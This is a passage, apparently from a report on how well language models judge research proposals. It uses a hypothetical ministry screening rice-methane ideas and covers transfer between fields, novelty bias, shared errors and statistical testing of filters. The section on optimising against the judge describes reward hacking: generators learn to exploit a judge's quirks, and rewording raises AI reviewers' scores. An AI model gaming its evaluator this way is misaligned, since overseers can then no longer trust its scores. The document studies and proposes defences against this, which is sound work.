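Gong and colleagues' study is closer to filtering ideas, because their judges saw neither methods nor results. A model turned each published paper into a short pitch with only the research question and its theoretical framing. The judge then predicted which of four journal tiers, from exceptional to limited, the paper was published in. Experts in each field had assigned journals to the tiers.

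Training a judge within a field worked well. After training on a few thousand examples, the best judge for each of eight social sciences picked the correct tier between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology) of the time. In management, the best judge scored 59.2%, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members, not counting ties.

Gong and colleagues then tested four judges trained only on management in the other seven fields. The largest, based on GPT-4.1, fell from 55.0% in management to an average of 37.9% in the other fields. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, fell from 59.2% to 32.4%. Model size mattered more than similarity between fields. Two leading models with no such training, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, averaged 34.3% and 30.9% across all eight fields, so the judges trained on management were at best slightly better outside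 their own field.

Part of what these judges learned from the management papers was probably which topics and phrases go with which journals, since the papers came from just 19 journals. Gong and colleagues argue against this explanation because untrained models, which were presumably exposed to text about journal prestige, did little better than chance. But an untrained model has never been shown which kinds of pitch go with which tier, so it couldn't use such cues even if they were plentiful. Such cues would also be less useful in a new field with different journals, which fits the drop in the judges' performance there.

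Two judges with similar scores on full management pitches differed widely when Gong and colleagues cut the pitches down to brief statements of the idea. The GPT-4.1 judge fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while a judge based on the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The small judge apparently depended on the framing and detail of a full pitch. A ministry that chose between the two by their scores on full pitches would have picked the wrong one for proposals in another format.

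However, the four tiers may make transfer look worse than it is. To name the right tier, a judge has to know where a field draws its boundaries as well as which ideas are better. When Gong and colleagues asked models which of two management pitches was better, the trained GPT-4.1 judge was right 84.3% of the time. GPT-5.2, with no special training, was right 78.7% of the time, although the untrained models had averaged only 31.1% at naming tiers in management. Training had therefore taught the judge more about boundaries than about ranking. Boundaries differ between fields, so a judge that fails to name tiers in sociology might still rank sociology pitches fairly well, and the ministry mostly needs a ranking.

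### Ratings from four sciences

Expert ratings are another kind of evidence about what fields share. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of AI-written hypotheses based on their own papers. A general model learned from biology, chemistry, medicine and social science together, and four others each learned from one of these fields. The table shows how often each model picked the hypothesis a scientist preferred, with the general model first and the field's own model second. The models score each hypothesis separately, so the order of the hypotheses doesn't affect the result, and guessing gives 50%.

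| Field | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 63% / 69% | 57% / 62% | 64% / 67% |
| Chemistry | 63% / 60% | 59% / 48% | 68% / 62% |
| Medicine | 62% / 67% | 66% / 60% | 68% / 66% |
| Social science | 63% / 64% | 62% / 62% | 64% / 67% |

In chemistry, the general model beat the specialist on all three qualities, and the specialist couldn't predict feasibility at all. Chemistry supplied only 3% of the papers in the survey, so the specialist had little training data. Ratings by biologists and doctors evidently helped predict chemists' ratings, which suggests that the fields share some standards. Biology supplied 68% of the papers, which was enough for a specialist to learn that field's own standards.

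The amount of training data doesn't fully explain how the specialists compared with the general model. Medicine supplied about twice as many papers as social science, yet its specialist lost to the general model on two of the three qualities, while the social-science specialist lost on none. The general model had trained on some ratings from every field, so these results show the value of pooling fields, not how a judge would do in a field it hadn't trained on.

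The reward models mostly match or exceed the 61.0% agreement rate between conference reviewers, but that rate is only a rough benchmark. It comes largely from computing conferences, where reviewers scored finished papers. Chemists might agree more or less often about untested hypotheses.

Accuracy fell more when a judge was tested on a different quality than when it was tested in a different field. A model trained only on novelty picked the more feasible hypothesis 41–49% of the time, depending on the field. That is worse than guessing, probably because the ideas that scientists find most novel are often harder to carry out. A ministry that used a judge trained on novelty to find practical proposals would therefore do worse than if it chose at random, even if the judge had been trained in agronomy.

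### What carries over

A judge that works in two fields may have a general sense of merit, or it may recognise features that make papers popular in any field. A new tool that many people can use will collect citations in physics as well as in computer science. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, a judge compared a method for training language models with a method for generating training data. It correctly chose the first, partly on the grounds that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer in a field where ways of producing data change quickly. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it doesn't address whether either method works.

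Author fame and fashionable topics can't explain all of the judges' success. Tong and colleagues tested their Qwen3 judges on pairs of papers linked to the same academic and on pairs with very similar topics, and training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points. The judges must also have learned to use other differences, which could include the quality of the ideas, the results or the writing in the abstracts.

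Tests on other measures of success don't settle the question either. The 30-billion-parameter judge, trained only on citations, picked the paper with the higher review score 88.5% of the time and the paper with more online attention 86.3% of the time. The first result suggests that the judge can recognize quality. But the online attention score comes from Altmetric, which counts mentions in places such as social media and the news and doesn't measure quality. Since the judge predicts both scores almost equally well, it may have learned only what people like.

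The 88.5% also came from an easy test. Tong and colleagues used only the top and bottom tenth of papers submitted to ICLR each year, and the judge could read about results in the abstracts. When Xin and colleagues removed the results and included less extreme pairs, a judge trained on citations picked the better-reviewed idea barely more often than chance. The apparent transfer from citations to reviews may therefore depend on seeing how a study turned out.

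Of these tests, only the one by Mule and colleagues used measured results in new areas, and training gave little or no advantage over GPT-5. So the evidence that training transfers is stronger for predicting how people receive research than for predicting whether an idea works. The studies are hard to compare, though, because Mule and colleagues used a smaller model and included close contests. Large models trained on measured results might transfer better, as large models did in the other studies.

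If judges mainly transfer their ability to predict how work will be received, a judge trained in another field would probably favour the ministry's bacterium proposal over drainage. An engineered organism that eats methane would attract papers and headlines, while draining a field for a week is already familiar. That preference might be right if the ministry wants a discovery, but it is little help in telling which proposal would cut more methane per dollar.

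### Borrowing a judge or using a general model

A ministry without labels can use a leading general-purpose model instead of a judge trained in another field, and in new fields this has worked about as well. In Tong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 scored 79.7% on the 752 pairs from outside computer science with no training as a judge, while the two largest judges trained on computer science scored 74.3% and 81.3%. GPT-5 matched the judge that Mule and colleagues had trained to answer directly. In the social sciences, the judges trained in other fields were at most a few points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

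The figure for GPT-5.4 may be inflated, because those papers date from 2024 or earlier and its training data may have included discussion of the famous ones. But newer models have since surpassed all these general models, while a judge trained in another field stays the same until someone retrains it.

Small trained judges are much cheaper to use. Gong and colleagues estimate that judging 100 pitches costs about a tenth of a cent with their smallest model and more than $10 with a leading reasoning model that answers each one eight times. Training GPT-4.1-nano costs about $10 per field. If the ministry could find a few thousand agronomic ideas with suitable labels, it would probably do better to train its own judge than to borrow one from another field. The main expense would be getting labels that record what happened when ideas were tried in the field.

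### Every test field had a large literature

The underlying models had learned about physics, biology, economics and sociology from huge collections of text before they were trained as judges, so none of these fields was unfamiliar to them in the ordinary sense. A judge trained on computer science could therefore learn a rule such as "prefer methods that others can build on" and apply it to physics using knowledge it already had. The experiments test whether judging skill can combine with existing knowledge, but not what happens when that knowledge is missing.

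The Qwen2.5 judges' weaker performance on papers from 2025 suggests that a judge may do worse in a field it knows little about. These judges had the same training in judging as the others but older general knowledge, and they lost accuracy within about a year. A judge would lack far more than a year's worth of knowledge when assessing ideas about a language with few speakers or a farming practice that nobody has written about.

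Tests like these are also hard to build for such subjects. Tong and colleagues needed pairs of papers from the same narrow area and period with clearly different numbers of citations, and Gong and colleagues needed journals that experts could sort into tiers, but a subject with a dozen papers has neither. Tests are even harder to build for ideas without precedent, because every label in these studies comes from finished work, and all the labels except the scientists' ratings depend on how that work turned out or how others received it.

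## Where should a model's judgement be expected to fail?

Nobody has tested language models as judges on subjects with hardly any literature, so we have to predict how they would perform there from explanations of why they fail elsewhere. Researchers have proposed at least six such explanations.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Suppose farmers in one district tried draining their rice fields in mid-season but gave up because the canal company delivers water on a fixed schedule, and they couldn't refill the fields in time. The local agricultural officer knows this, but nobody published it. A model that had read everything published about rice would still recommend drainage there.

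Scientists seldom publish failed experiments, and a laboratory's know-how mostly stays in the laboratory. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* argues that little of this knowledge reaches a model's training data. Its evidence is indirect, because it comes from counting how often scientists and models proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction that one thing has no effect on another. Scientists proposed null hypotheses in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper proposed one, no model did. The gap remained when models could search the web. Versions of the models without the training that makes chatbots agreeable did not consistently do better, so that training probably isn't the main cause.

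This shows that models seldom predict that there will be no effect, but they might still recognise a proposal that is bound to fail. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* comes closer to testing judges. In a blind study with 26 starting points, a judge that read only the final text often couldn't tell an idea that somebody had carried out from an untested one. Letting the judge search the literature did not remove the problem.

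Human experts don't know about most unpublished failures either, and a judge can sometimes work out that an idea will fail without having read about it. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the best model usually predicted correctly whether a change to a program would help or hurt. People can also write down the missing knowledge. The ministry could ask its field officers for a page on what farmers have already tried, and give it to the judge. If the page reverses many of the verdicts, the judge had been missing knowledge that isn't in the literature.

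### Judging work the model could not do itself

Extra facts help a judge only if it can reason with them, and judging may depend on the same abilities as doing the work. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using deliberately damaged answers. In one example, a command meant to delete inactive accounts from a database is missing its condition, so it deletes every account.

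A small model revised each damaged answer twice, once with a hint about the fault and once without. The researchers kept the cases where only the revision with the hint removed the fault, so they knew which revision was better, and asked a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, to choose between them. Gemini was right 87.7% of the time on faults it could repair without a hint, and 72.2% on faults it could repair only with one.

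The difference may arise because some faults are hard for anyone to see, and therefore hard both to repair and to judge. Users can treat a failed repair as a warning whether or not this explanation is right. The result may not apply to research ideas, because an untested idea seldom has a single fault with a known repair.

A model may also judge work poorly even when it can do that work itself. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four leading models grade 224 exam answers by high-school students. Although such models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, none matched the expert's mark on more than 38% of the answers, while a second human grader matched it on 82% of a sample of 50. In *Ideation Arena*, too, the model that wrote the best proposals was only an average judge.

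A model can also misjudge an answer by relying on its own knowledge, which may be wrong, instead of the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models marked answers to factual questions against a reference answer. In some cases the study replaced the reference with a wrong answer, so a judge should have marked the matching wrong answer as correct. The table shows accuracy on one set of science questions, where guessing would give 50%.

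| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| The same Qwen3 model, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Many of the models marked answers by their own beliefs when a false reference answer contradicted those beliefs. They understood the task, because their accuracy hardly fell when the false reference matched what they already believed. Larger models were no better at following the reference, and detailed instructions did not solve the problem. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 did much better, so this failure may be disappearing. These results also come from the most absurd false references, and GPT-4o still marked 77.1% of answers correctly when the false references were plausible.

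The opposite failure also occurs. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with access to a computer checked whether a program had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one of them, which had earlier received a false warning attributed to an expert, still judged that the program had failed.

Lee and colleagues found that judges resisted a false reference more when it named somebody famous, about whom a model has strong beliefs. We would therefore expect a judge in an unfamiliar field to ignore supplied information less often, and perhaps to accept it too readily. The ministry can test for both errors by giving the judge the same proposal twice, once with a note that an earlier trial succeeded and once with a note that it failed. A judge that ignores the notes will give the same verdict both times, while one that accepts them too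 readily will follow a note even when it contradicts the rest of the evidence.

### A preference for the familiar

A language model learns to predict what text comes next, so it might give low ratings to ideas unlike anything in its training data. If so, a filter that uses one would discard the most original ideas, which may be the ones people most hoped to find.

The most direct test is a study by Machado (2026) of 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) describes the study, in which GPT-4o compared the proposals in pairs and chose which should get funding. People were more likely to fund proposals that human reviewers had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not. By this account, GPT-4o ignored novelty rather than penalizing it. The sample was small, and GPT-4o is an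 old model.

Models seem to score work higher when its authors call it new. Kousha and Thelwall looked for 282 phrases such as "a novel approach" in the abstracts of about 99,000 articles from a British research assessment. On a scale from 1 to 4, ChatGPT models scored abstracts with such a phrase about 0.1 points higher. Those articles may have been more original, so the phrases may not have caused the higher scores. But models that rewarded claims of novelty and overlooked novelty itself would produce the same result.

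Many automated research systems include a check that rejects ideas somebody has already published. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several of these checks. They disguised 95 recent papers as 380 new-looking proposals, which a check should reject. For ideas that a check should accept, they had a model write follow-ups to papers from late 2025 and kept 400 that shared a contribution with papers published after March 2026 but none with the most similar earlier papers.

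| Check | Disguised papers rejected | New ideas rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 98.5% |
| Check from Si and colleagues' 2024 study | 100% | 96% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 100% | 52% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 95% | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 3.8% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% |
| ClaimNov, the researchers' own | 97% | 1.5% |

(The researchers had to set the pass mark themselves for ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second AI Scientist, so those rows partly reflect their choices.)

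Four of the checks rejected between two-fifths and nearly all of the ideas that researchers went on to pursue, because they misclassified new ideas as old ones. This is a different fault from a bias against new ideas. The 2024 study's check still rejected 359 of the 380 disguised papers after each paper's original had been removed from the collection the check searched.

ClaimNov splits a proposal into two or three claims, looks for each among the claims of earlier papers, and shows the matches to a judge. The judge rejected 1.5% of the new ideas when it saw these matches, and 11.8% when it saw only summaries of similar papers. Organising the comparison better can therefore prevent many of these mistaken rejections. However, all 400 ideas in the test were follow-ups to recent papers, so it didn't show how the judge would treat an unprecedented idea.

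Some models may also detect novelty that their grades do not reflect. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) confirms that models grade novelty too close to the middle of the scale, which makes an exceptional idea look like a decent one. The researchers then trained a simple program to read a novelty grade from the numbers inside the model while it was reasoning, and gave that grade to the model before it answered. This improved performance by 22.3% over strong alternatives. The method requires access to the model's internals, which the companies selling the leading models do not provide.

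Human reviewers are a poor standard here. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at an American medical school in which 142 researchers each scored 15 of 150 short proposals. Nobody knew who had written or reviewed what. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals got lower ones. The effect was about as large as that of a reviewer's own expertise, which accounted for up to 1.1 points out of 10. (Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own field, probably because they could see more of the problems.)

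Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random, but they could not randomize how novel each proposal was, so they could not rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average. If a model scores novel proposals lower, that may also be because they are worse. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, reviewers expected the AI proposals that resembled no human paper to be much less successful than the human papers, so a judge that marks down strange ideas will often be right.

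Funding panels may not reward distinctive writing either. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* describes a study of proposals that two large American universities submitted between 2021 and 2025. Proposals written with more help from AI were more similar to work already funded, yet they were about four percentage points more likely to win funding from the National Institutes of Health. They also led to slightly more publications, though rarely to highly cited ones.

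A ministry would suspect that the model was biased towards familiar ideas if the shortlist was mostly well-studied practices, such as drainage, while proposals that agronomists called original ranked in the middle. It would still have to test a few of those original proposals to find out whether the model had misjudged them.

### Experts who disagree about what is good

Suppose half of all agronomists care most about methane and put the bacterium first, and the other half care most about farmers' incomes and put drainage first. A judge that always sides with one camp would agree with the experts 50% of the time on average, the same as guessing. Asking more experts would cancel out random noise in their opinions, but it would not resolve this split.

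A model can do harm in a field with competing schools of thought, because one model may read every proposal and so let one school decide everything. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a commercial model can carry its creators' political priorities into decisions about sensitive subjects, such as gender identity research.

That study also compared models with reviewers in four funding calls. The models' scores correlated fairly weakly with the reviewers' average, but individual reviewers' scores correlated even more weakly with each other. However, the best model agreed with individual reviewers less than they agreed with each other. As in *IdeaScientist*, an average was easier to match than one person's scores.

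There is little evidence that judges do worse in contested fields. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, a judge trained on social scientists' ratings predicted their preferences about as well as other judges predicted biologists'. Social scientists did give AI-written hypotheses the lowest ratings, and the researchers suggest that this is because social scientists hold so many competing theories. They found evidence against two other explanations, that the vocabulary was rarer and that the hypotheses were merely obvious. Social-science vocabulary was not rarer than that of biology or chemistry in a large sample of training text, and social scientists rated the hypotheses as improbable. But the differences in ratings between fields were small, and they concern how well models generate hypotheses rather than how well they judge them.

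That result suggests that a judge can learn a field's standards, or even one camp's, if somebody says which ones to use. The ministry could ask its judge to rank the proposals once by their effect on methane and once by their effect on farmers' incomes. If the two shortlists hardly overlap, no single ranking can be right, and the ministry itself has to choose between the aims.

### Errors that generator and judge share

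A generator that hasn't learned that methane escapes from the mud by several routes may propose the loudspeaker. A judge that is the same model, or was trained on much the same text, may not have learned this either. A shared error does more damage than one the judge doesn't share, because the generator makes many proposals that rest on it and the judge approves them all.

The study of damaged answers offers weak evidence that judges share blind spots. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the properly repaired answer 80.9% of the time for faults that Qwen3-8B had missed without a hint, but only 54.6% of the time for those that Gemini 3 Flash had missed. The faults that Gemini 3 Flash missed may be blind spots of the whole Gemini family, or they may just be harder, since Gemini 3 Flash is a much better model than Qwen3-8B and missed far fewer. Iyengar's data showed overlap between judges more clearly, since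 many of the same wrong answers fooled most of them.

Models can also favour machine-written text. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) compared one human-written and three AI-written proposals for each of eight projects. AI reviewers scored the AI-written proposals roughly a point higher than the human-written ones, while human reviewers showed no such preference. The sample is small, but the ideas cannot explain the difference, because all four versions of a project shared the same human-conceived idea and differed only in planning and writing.

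Such a bonus distorts a ranking only when proposals from different sources compete, which could also happen if the ministry used generators from several companies and a judge from one of them. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* reports that judges from Google and DeepSeek favoured research questions written by GPT-5.5, which suggests that the preference can extend beyond a model's own family.

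Familiarity can also help a judge. Mao and colleagues tested judges on students' answers and found that they marked models' answers more accurately. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark on 67.6% of the models' answers and 37.7% of the students'. They also found that students' mistakes were far more varied than models' mistakes, which followed a few predictable patterns. These results are mildly reassuring for a ministry that filters only machine-written proposals. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra also judged its own research ideas about as well as could be expected.

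Models also differ in the errors they make. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 recent articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. Hamroun then planted a flaw in each article, and detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5% across models. Because models differ this much, a second one will often catch what the first missed, but it will also raise many objections that editors had not considered fatal.

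The ministry should therefore worry more when judges from different companies agree with each other but not with an agronomist than when the judges disagree among themselves. If several judges approve the loudspeaker for the same wrong reason, adding another is unlikely to help.

### Optimising against the judge

A judge's score reflects partly quality and partly error, so the idea with the top score is usually overrated. If the pool of proposals is fixed, the harm is limited to that overrating, but it continues if the generator learns from the scores. Suppose the proposals are for reducing methane, and the judge slightly overrates any that mention satellite monitoring. Exploiting such a flaw is usually easier than finding a better way to reduce methane, so a generator trained to raise its score will learn by trial and error to mention satellites, and before long every proposal will do so.

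*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested what happens when a language model's answers are optimised against an imperfect judge. Collecting enough human opinions was too expensive, so the experiment used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller reward models as proxies for it. As the answers were optimised against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell. Larger proxies trained on more data allowed more optimisation before the true score began to fall.

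When the system simply picked the best-scored of *n* answers, the gain in the true score roughly followed

*d* × (α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the reward model, and *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gain peaks when *d* reaches α/(2β) and shrinks after that.

For selection, *d* grows slowly with pool size, from 1.2 for a pool of 10 to 2.4 for 1,000 and 2.9 for 10,000. A ministry that picks from one pool therefore puts limited pressure on its judge, even if it makes the pool ten times larger. In training, *d* can keep growing because each round starts where the last one stopped. Nobody has measured α and β for research ideas, so it is unknown whether 1,000 proposals would already take the ministry past the peak.

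Tong and colleagues trained an idea generator with a small version of their citation-trained judge. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025, the generator read the title and abstract and wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every idea with every other, and the generator's reward for an idea was the share of comparisons it won.

Three other models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then voted on which ideas had more potential impact. They chose the trained 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas over those of its untrained version for 81.5% of the test papers, and for 83.0% of papers that appeared after the training period. The trained generator also won 54.2% of its comparisons with the three voting models themselves, up from 30.3% before training.

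Since the voters had no part in the training, the generator can't have succeeded only by exploiting quirks of the small judge. It could still have exploited quirks that language models share, and one result makes this a serious possibility. When Tong and colleagues used an ordinary small model with no citation training as the judge, the generator still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on what the judge had learned from citations. That judge may already have been fairly good at assessing ideas, or the generator may have learned to write text that language models rate highly.

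Only experiments could show which of these explanations is right, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they carried out none of the ideas. The AI ideas in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues also impressed their first readers, but lost their lead over human ideas when people tried them.

Models that judge ideas have flaws that can be exploited. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that rewording alone can raise an AI reviewer's score. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* notes that a judge without access to the literature can reward an idea for leaving out the earlier work it depends on, and penalise one that cites it. A generator trained against such a judge would learn to stop citing earlier work.

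*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) presents one defence, an add-on that describes a proposal's style to the judge and explains how to disregard it. The ministry can also stop training early or replace the judge periodically. To decide when, it could have an agronomist score a few proposals from each round without knowing which round they came from. If the judge's scores keep rising while the agronomist's do not, further training is only teaching the generator to get higher scores from the judge. An earlier warning, which takes less work to detect, is that proposals start to share the same phrases and features.

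### Which causes have the best evidence

All six failures would matter less if human reviewers were no better. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that, on every measure they could construct, AI reviews of journal articles beat those of well-paid experts. This is strong evidence about finished articles, where a reviewer can check the data and the argument, but much weaker evidence about untested ideas. A review can also be useful without ranking the work correctly.

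The evidence of failure is strongest for generators optimised against the judge. The mechanism follows from simple arithmetic, Gao and colleagues demonstrated it in a controlled experiment, and judges of research have known flaws that a generator could learn to exploit. The evidence does not include a case in which people carried out ideas generated before and after such training.

The evidence for shared errors is the second strongest. Researchers have measured these errors directly on problems with right answers, and the preference for machine-written proposals appeared even when the ideas were the same. The evidence linking a model's judgement to its own ability ranks third. Those experiments are careful, but they cover damaged answers and factual questions, and the newest models tested already resist one of the two failures.

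The evidence that models prefer familiar ideas is mixed. Several novelty checks clearly reject new ideas, but better ones don't, and GPT-4o neither rewards nor penalises novelty, whereas the theory predicts a penalty. In fields where experts disagree, the evidence mainly shows that AI ideas are less welcome, not that judges rank ideas less accurately. There is the least direct evidence that models judge worse where knowledge hasn't been written down, although it is hard to believe that this makes no difference.

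Ranking the causes by how closely they are tied to unfamiliar fields would almost reverse this order. Missing knowledge is the main worry where little has been written, and a preference for the familiar is the main worry for ideas without precedent. Weak ability is partly specific to unfamiliar fields, since a model can do less in a subject its training data barely covers. Disagreement depends on the field rather than on how much the model has learned about it. Economists, for example, can disagree as much as anyone despite their vast literature.

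Shared errors and optimisation occur in every field, but they are harder to notice where nobody has the results that would expose them. The same lack of results probably explains why the causes of failure most specific to unfamiliar fields have the weakest evidence. A judge's good record in machine learning is therefore little reason to dismiss those causes.

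## How can a filter be tested in a new field?

The agriculture ministry has no record of how well its judge handles rice proposals, but it can create one by running the filter on a real pool of 1,000 proposals and having people check a sample of the verdicts before it relies on any. This takes about 200 hours of expert time, plus the ten field trials that the ministry already planned to fund.

### Planning the trial

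The ministry writes down what it means by a good proposal before anyone sees a verdict. A good proposal might have to cut methane by at least a fifth, not reduce the harvest, and have a price that farmers would pay. Without a fixed definition, the ministry could always find some sense of "good" in which the shortlist did well.

Next it plants proposals whose quality it already knows. These should ideally come from its own files, because a judge may remember the outcome of a published trial. Twenty that worked and twenty that failed are enough to expose a very poor filter, but not to measure a decent one precisely. If the filter keeps 16 of the 20 that worked, its recall on such ideas could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Somebody also once thought each planted proposal worth a trial, so the set may differ from what a generator writes. The test therefore still needs a sample from the real pool,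 and the planted proposals can also be used to test the experts who rate that sample.

A model then rewrites every proposal in the same format and at the same length, to hide which ones were planted. Somebody should spot-check the rewrites, because the model may fix a weak proposal's flaws while rewriting it. If the judge compares pairs, it gets each pair in both orders. The ministry also runs a crude filter, such as a keyword search, to find out whether the language model adds anything.

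After the filter has run, experts rate a random sample of the proposals it kept and another of those it rejected. They get both samples and the plants in one shuffled pile. Three experts rate each proposal independently, and may then discuss their scores. If a rating takes 32 minutes, the average in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, then 90 sampled proposals and 40 plants take roughly 200 hours, compared with 1,600 for the whole pool.

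The field trials come last. If a twentieth of the rejected proposals are good, three chosen at random have only a 14% chance of including a good one. The ministry learns more by trying three rejected proposals that the experts liked, because in those cases either the filter or the experts must be wrong. The other seven trials can test shortlisted proposals.

### How many good ideas did the filter lose?

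Suppose the filter keeps 100 of the 1,000 proposals, and the experts' ratings come out like this:

| | Proposals | Rated by experts | Good in the sample | Estimated good in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kept | 100 | 30 | 9 (30%) | 30 |
| Rejected | 900 | 60 | 3 (5%) | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 90 | | 75 |

The filter kept an estimated 30 of 75 good proposals, a recall of 40%. Good proposals make up 30% of the shortlist, four times their 7.5% share of the pool. This is unlikely to be luck, since a random filter would do this well only about once in 500 trials.

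The recall is far less certain. Finding 3 good proposals in a sample of 60 is consistent with a true share of about 1% to 14% (the 95% interval), or 9 to 126 of the 900. Even if the shortlist has exactly 30 good proposals, the recall could be between 19% and 77%. The number on the shortlist is also uncertain, because 9 out of 30 is consistent with a share of 15% to 49%.

This estimate is imprecise because each good proposal found in the rejected sample represents 15 in the pile. If the experts had found two, the estimated recall would have been 50%, and if they had found four, 33%. Even if they had found none, the filter could still have rejected about 45 good proposals. When a sample of *n* contains no good ideas, the true share could be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 5%.

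A ministry that wants to know its recall therefore has to read many more rejected proposals. If it read 300 and found 15 good ones, the interval for recall would narrow to roughly 29–54%. If experts can rate only 90 proposals, about three-quarters of those should come from the rejected pile. If the judge gives scores, the experts can read more of the proposals that scored just below the cutoff, where good ideas are more likely, as long as the calculation gives each of those less weight. But they still need to read some of the lowest-scoring proposals, because the judge may have given an unprecedented idea a very low score.

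How much this matters depends on what the filter is for. Ten random proposals from this shortlist would include at least one good one 97% of the time, compared with 54% for ten from the pool. That is enough for a ministry that needs one working method, even if the filter lost most of the good ideas, but not for a funder that owes every applicant a fair hearing.

### Correcting for known errors

The experts make mistakes as well, and the plants show how often. If experts approve a known share of good proposals (their recall) and a known share of bad ones (their false-positive rate), then

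observed share = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × true share.

Solving for the true share gives a standard correction, named after the statisticians Rogan and Gladen:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Suppose the experts recognise 80% of good proposals and wrongly approve 3% of bad ones. They approved 5% of the rejected pile, but only 2.6% of it would then be good, which means 23 lost proposals instead of 45. The estimated share of good proposals on the shortlist would rise from 30% to 35%, and the filter's estimated recall from 40% to 60%. A small error rate makes a big difference here because nearly everything in the rejected pile is bad. Twenty planted bad proposals are too few to distinguish a 3% error rate from zero.

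The ministry can use the same formula with the judge's results to estimate how many good proposals a new pool contains. In the example, the filter's recall was 40% and it kept 7.6% of the bad proposals. If it keeps 120 of the next 1,000, the formula gives an estimate of about 14% good proposals in the pool. But if the true recall was 77% or 19%, the estimate would be 7% or 34%. The formula estimates only the total, so it doesn't show which proposals are good.

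*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with newer methods. One of them, prediction-powered inference, averages the judge's verdicts over the whole pool, then adds the average difference between the experts' verdicts and the judge's on the proposals that both have labelled. The paper's own method estimates the true share and the judge's two error rates together, and allows only error rates that are plausible given the expert labels.

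When cases were also grouped by the judge's confidence, the method had up to 30% less squared error than the best alternative, roughly the improvement that 40% more expert labels would give. The gains were largest where labels were scarce. However, the method was tested on judging language models' answers, and any such method assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled cases.

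### Funders that have published their errors

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, has published an unusually full record of how its filter performed. It receives 500–700 applications a year for biomedical grants and funds just over 5% of them. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the filter, which uses three small language models trained on the foundation's earlier proposals and their review scores. The filter flags a proposal only if all three models place it in the bottom class. Two experienced reviewers then check each flagged proposal, and it stays in the competition if either has a reasonable doubt about removing it.

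In 2022 the foundation ran this filter in secret while 546 proposals went through the ordinary process. The filter flagged 116 and the reviewers restored 30 of them, so together they would have removed 86. One of those 86 won a grant. The foundation probably funded about 30 proposals that year, so it would have lost roughly one in thirty of them. Removing 86 proposals at random would have lost about five funded ones. The filter therefore did better than random removal, though the difference could be luck.

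The human check did not help much. None of the 30 rescued proposals reached the interview stage, and the reviewers had agreed to drop the one flagged proposal that later won a grant. The foundation had also given them 13 proposals that no model had flagged. They recommended dropping one of these, which also won a grant. Both winners looked very different from what the programme usually funds, and one would expect a filter trained on past decisions to miss such ideas.

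The next year the foundation used the filter in its actual selection. It flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and reviewers put 35 of those back. Nobody knows whether any of the other 63 deserved a grant, because they never got a full review. A funder can therefore best measure how many good proposals its filter rejects by doing a hidden run, or later by sending a few rejected proposals for full review anyway. The ministry can do a hidden run too, even though it lacks the years of scored proposals needed to build the foundation's filter.

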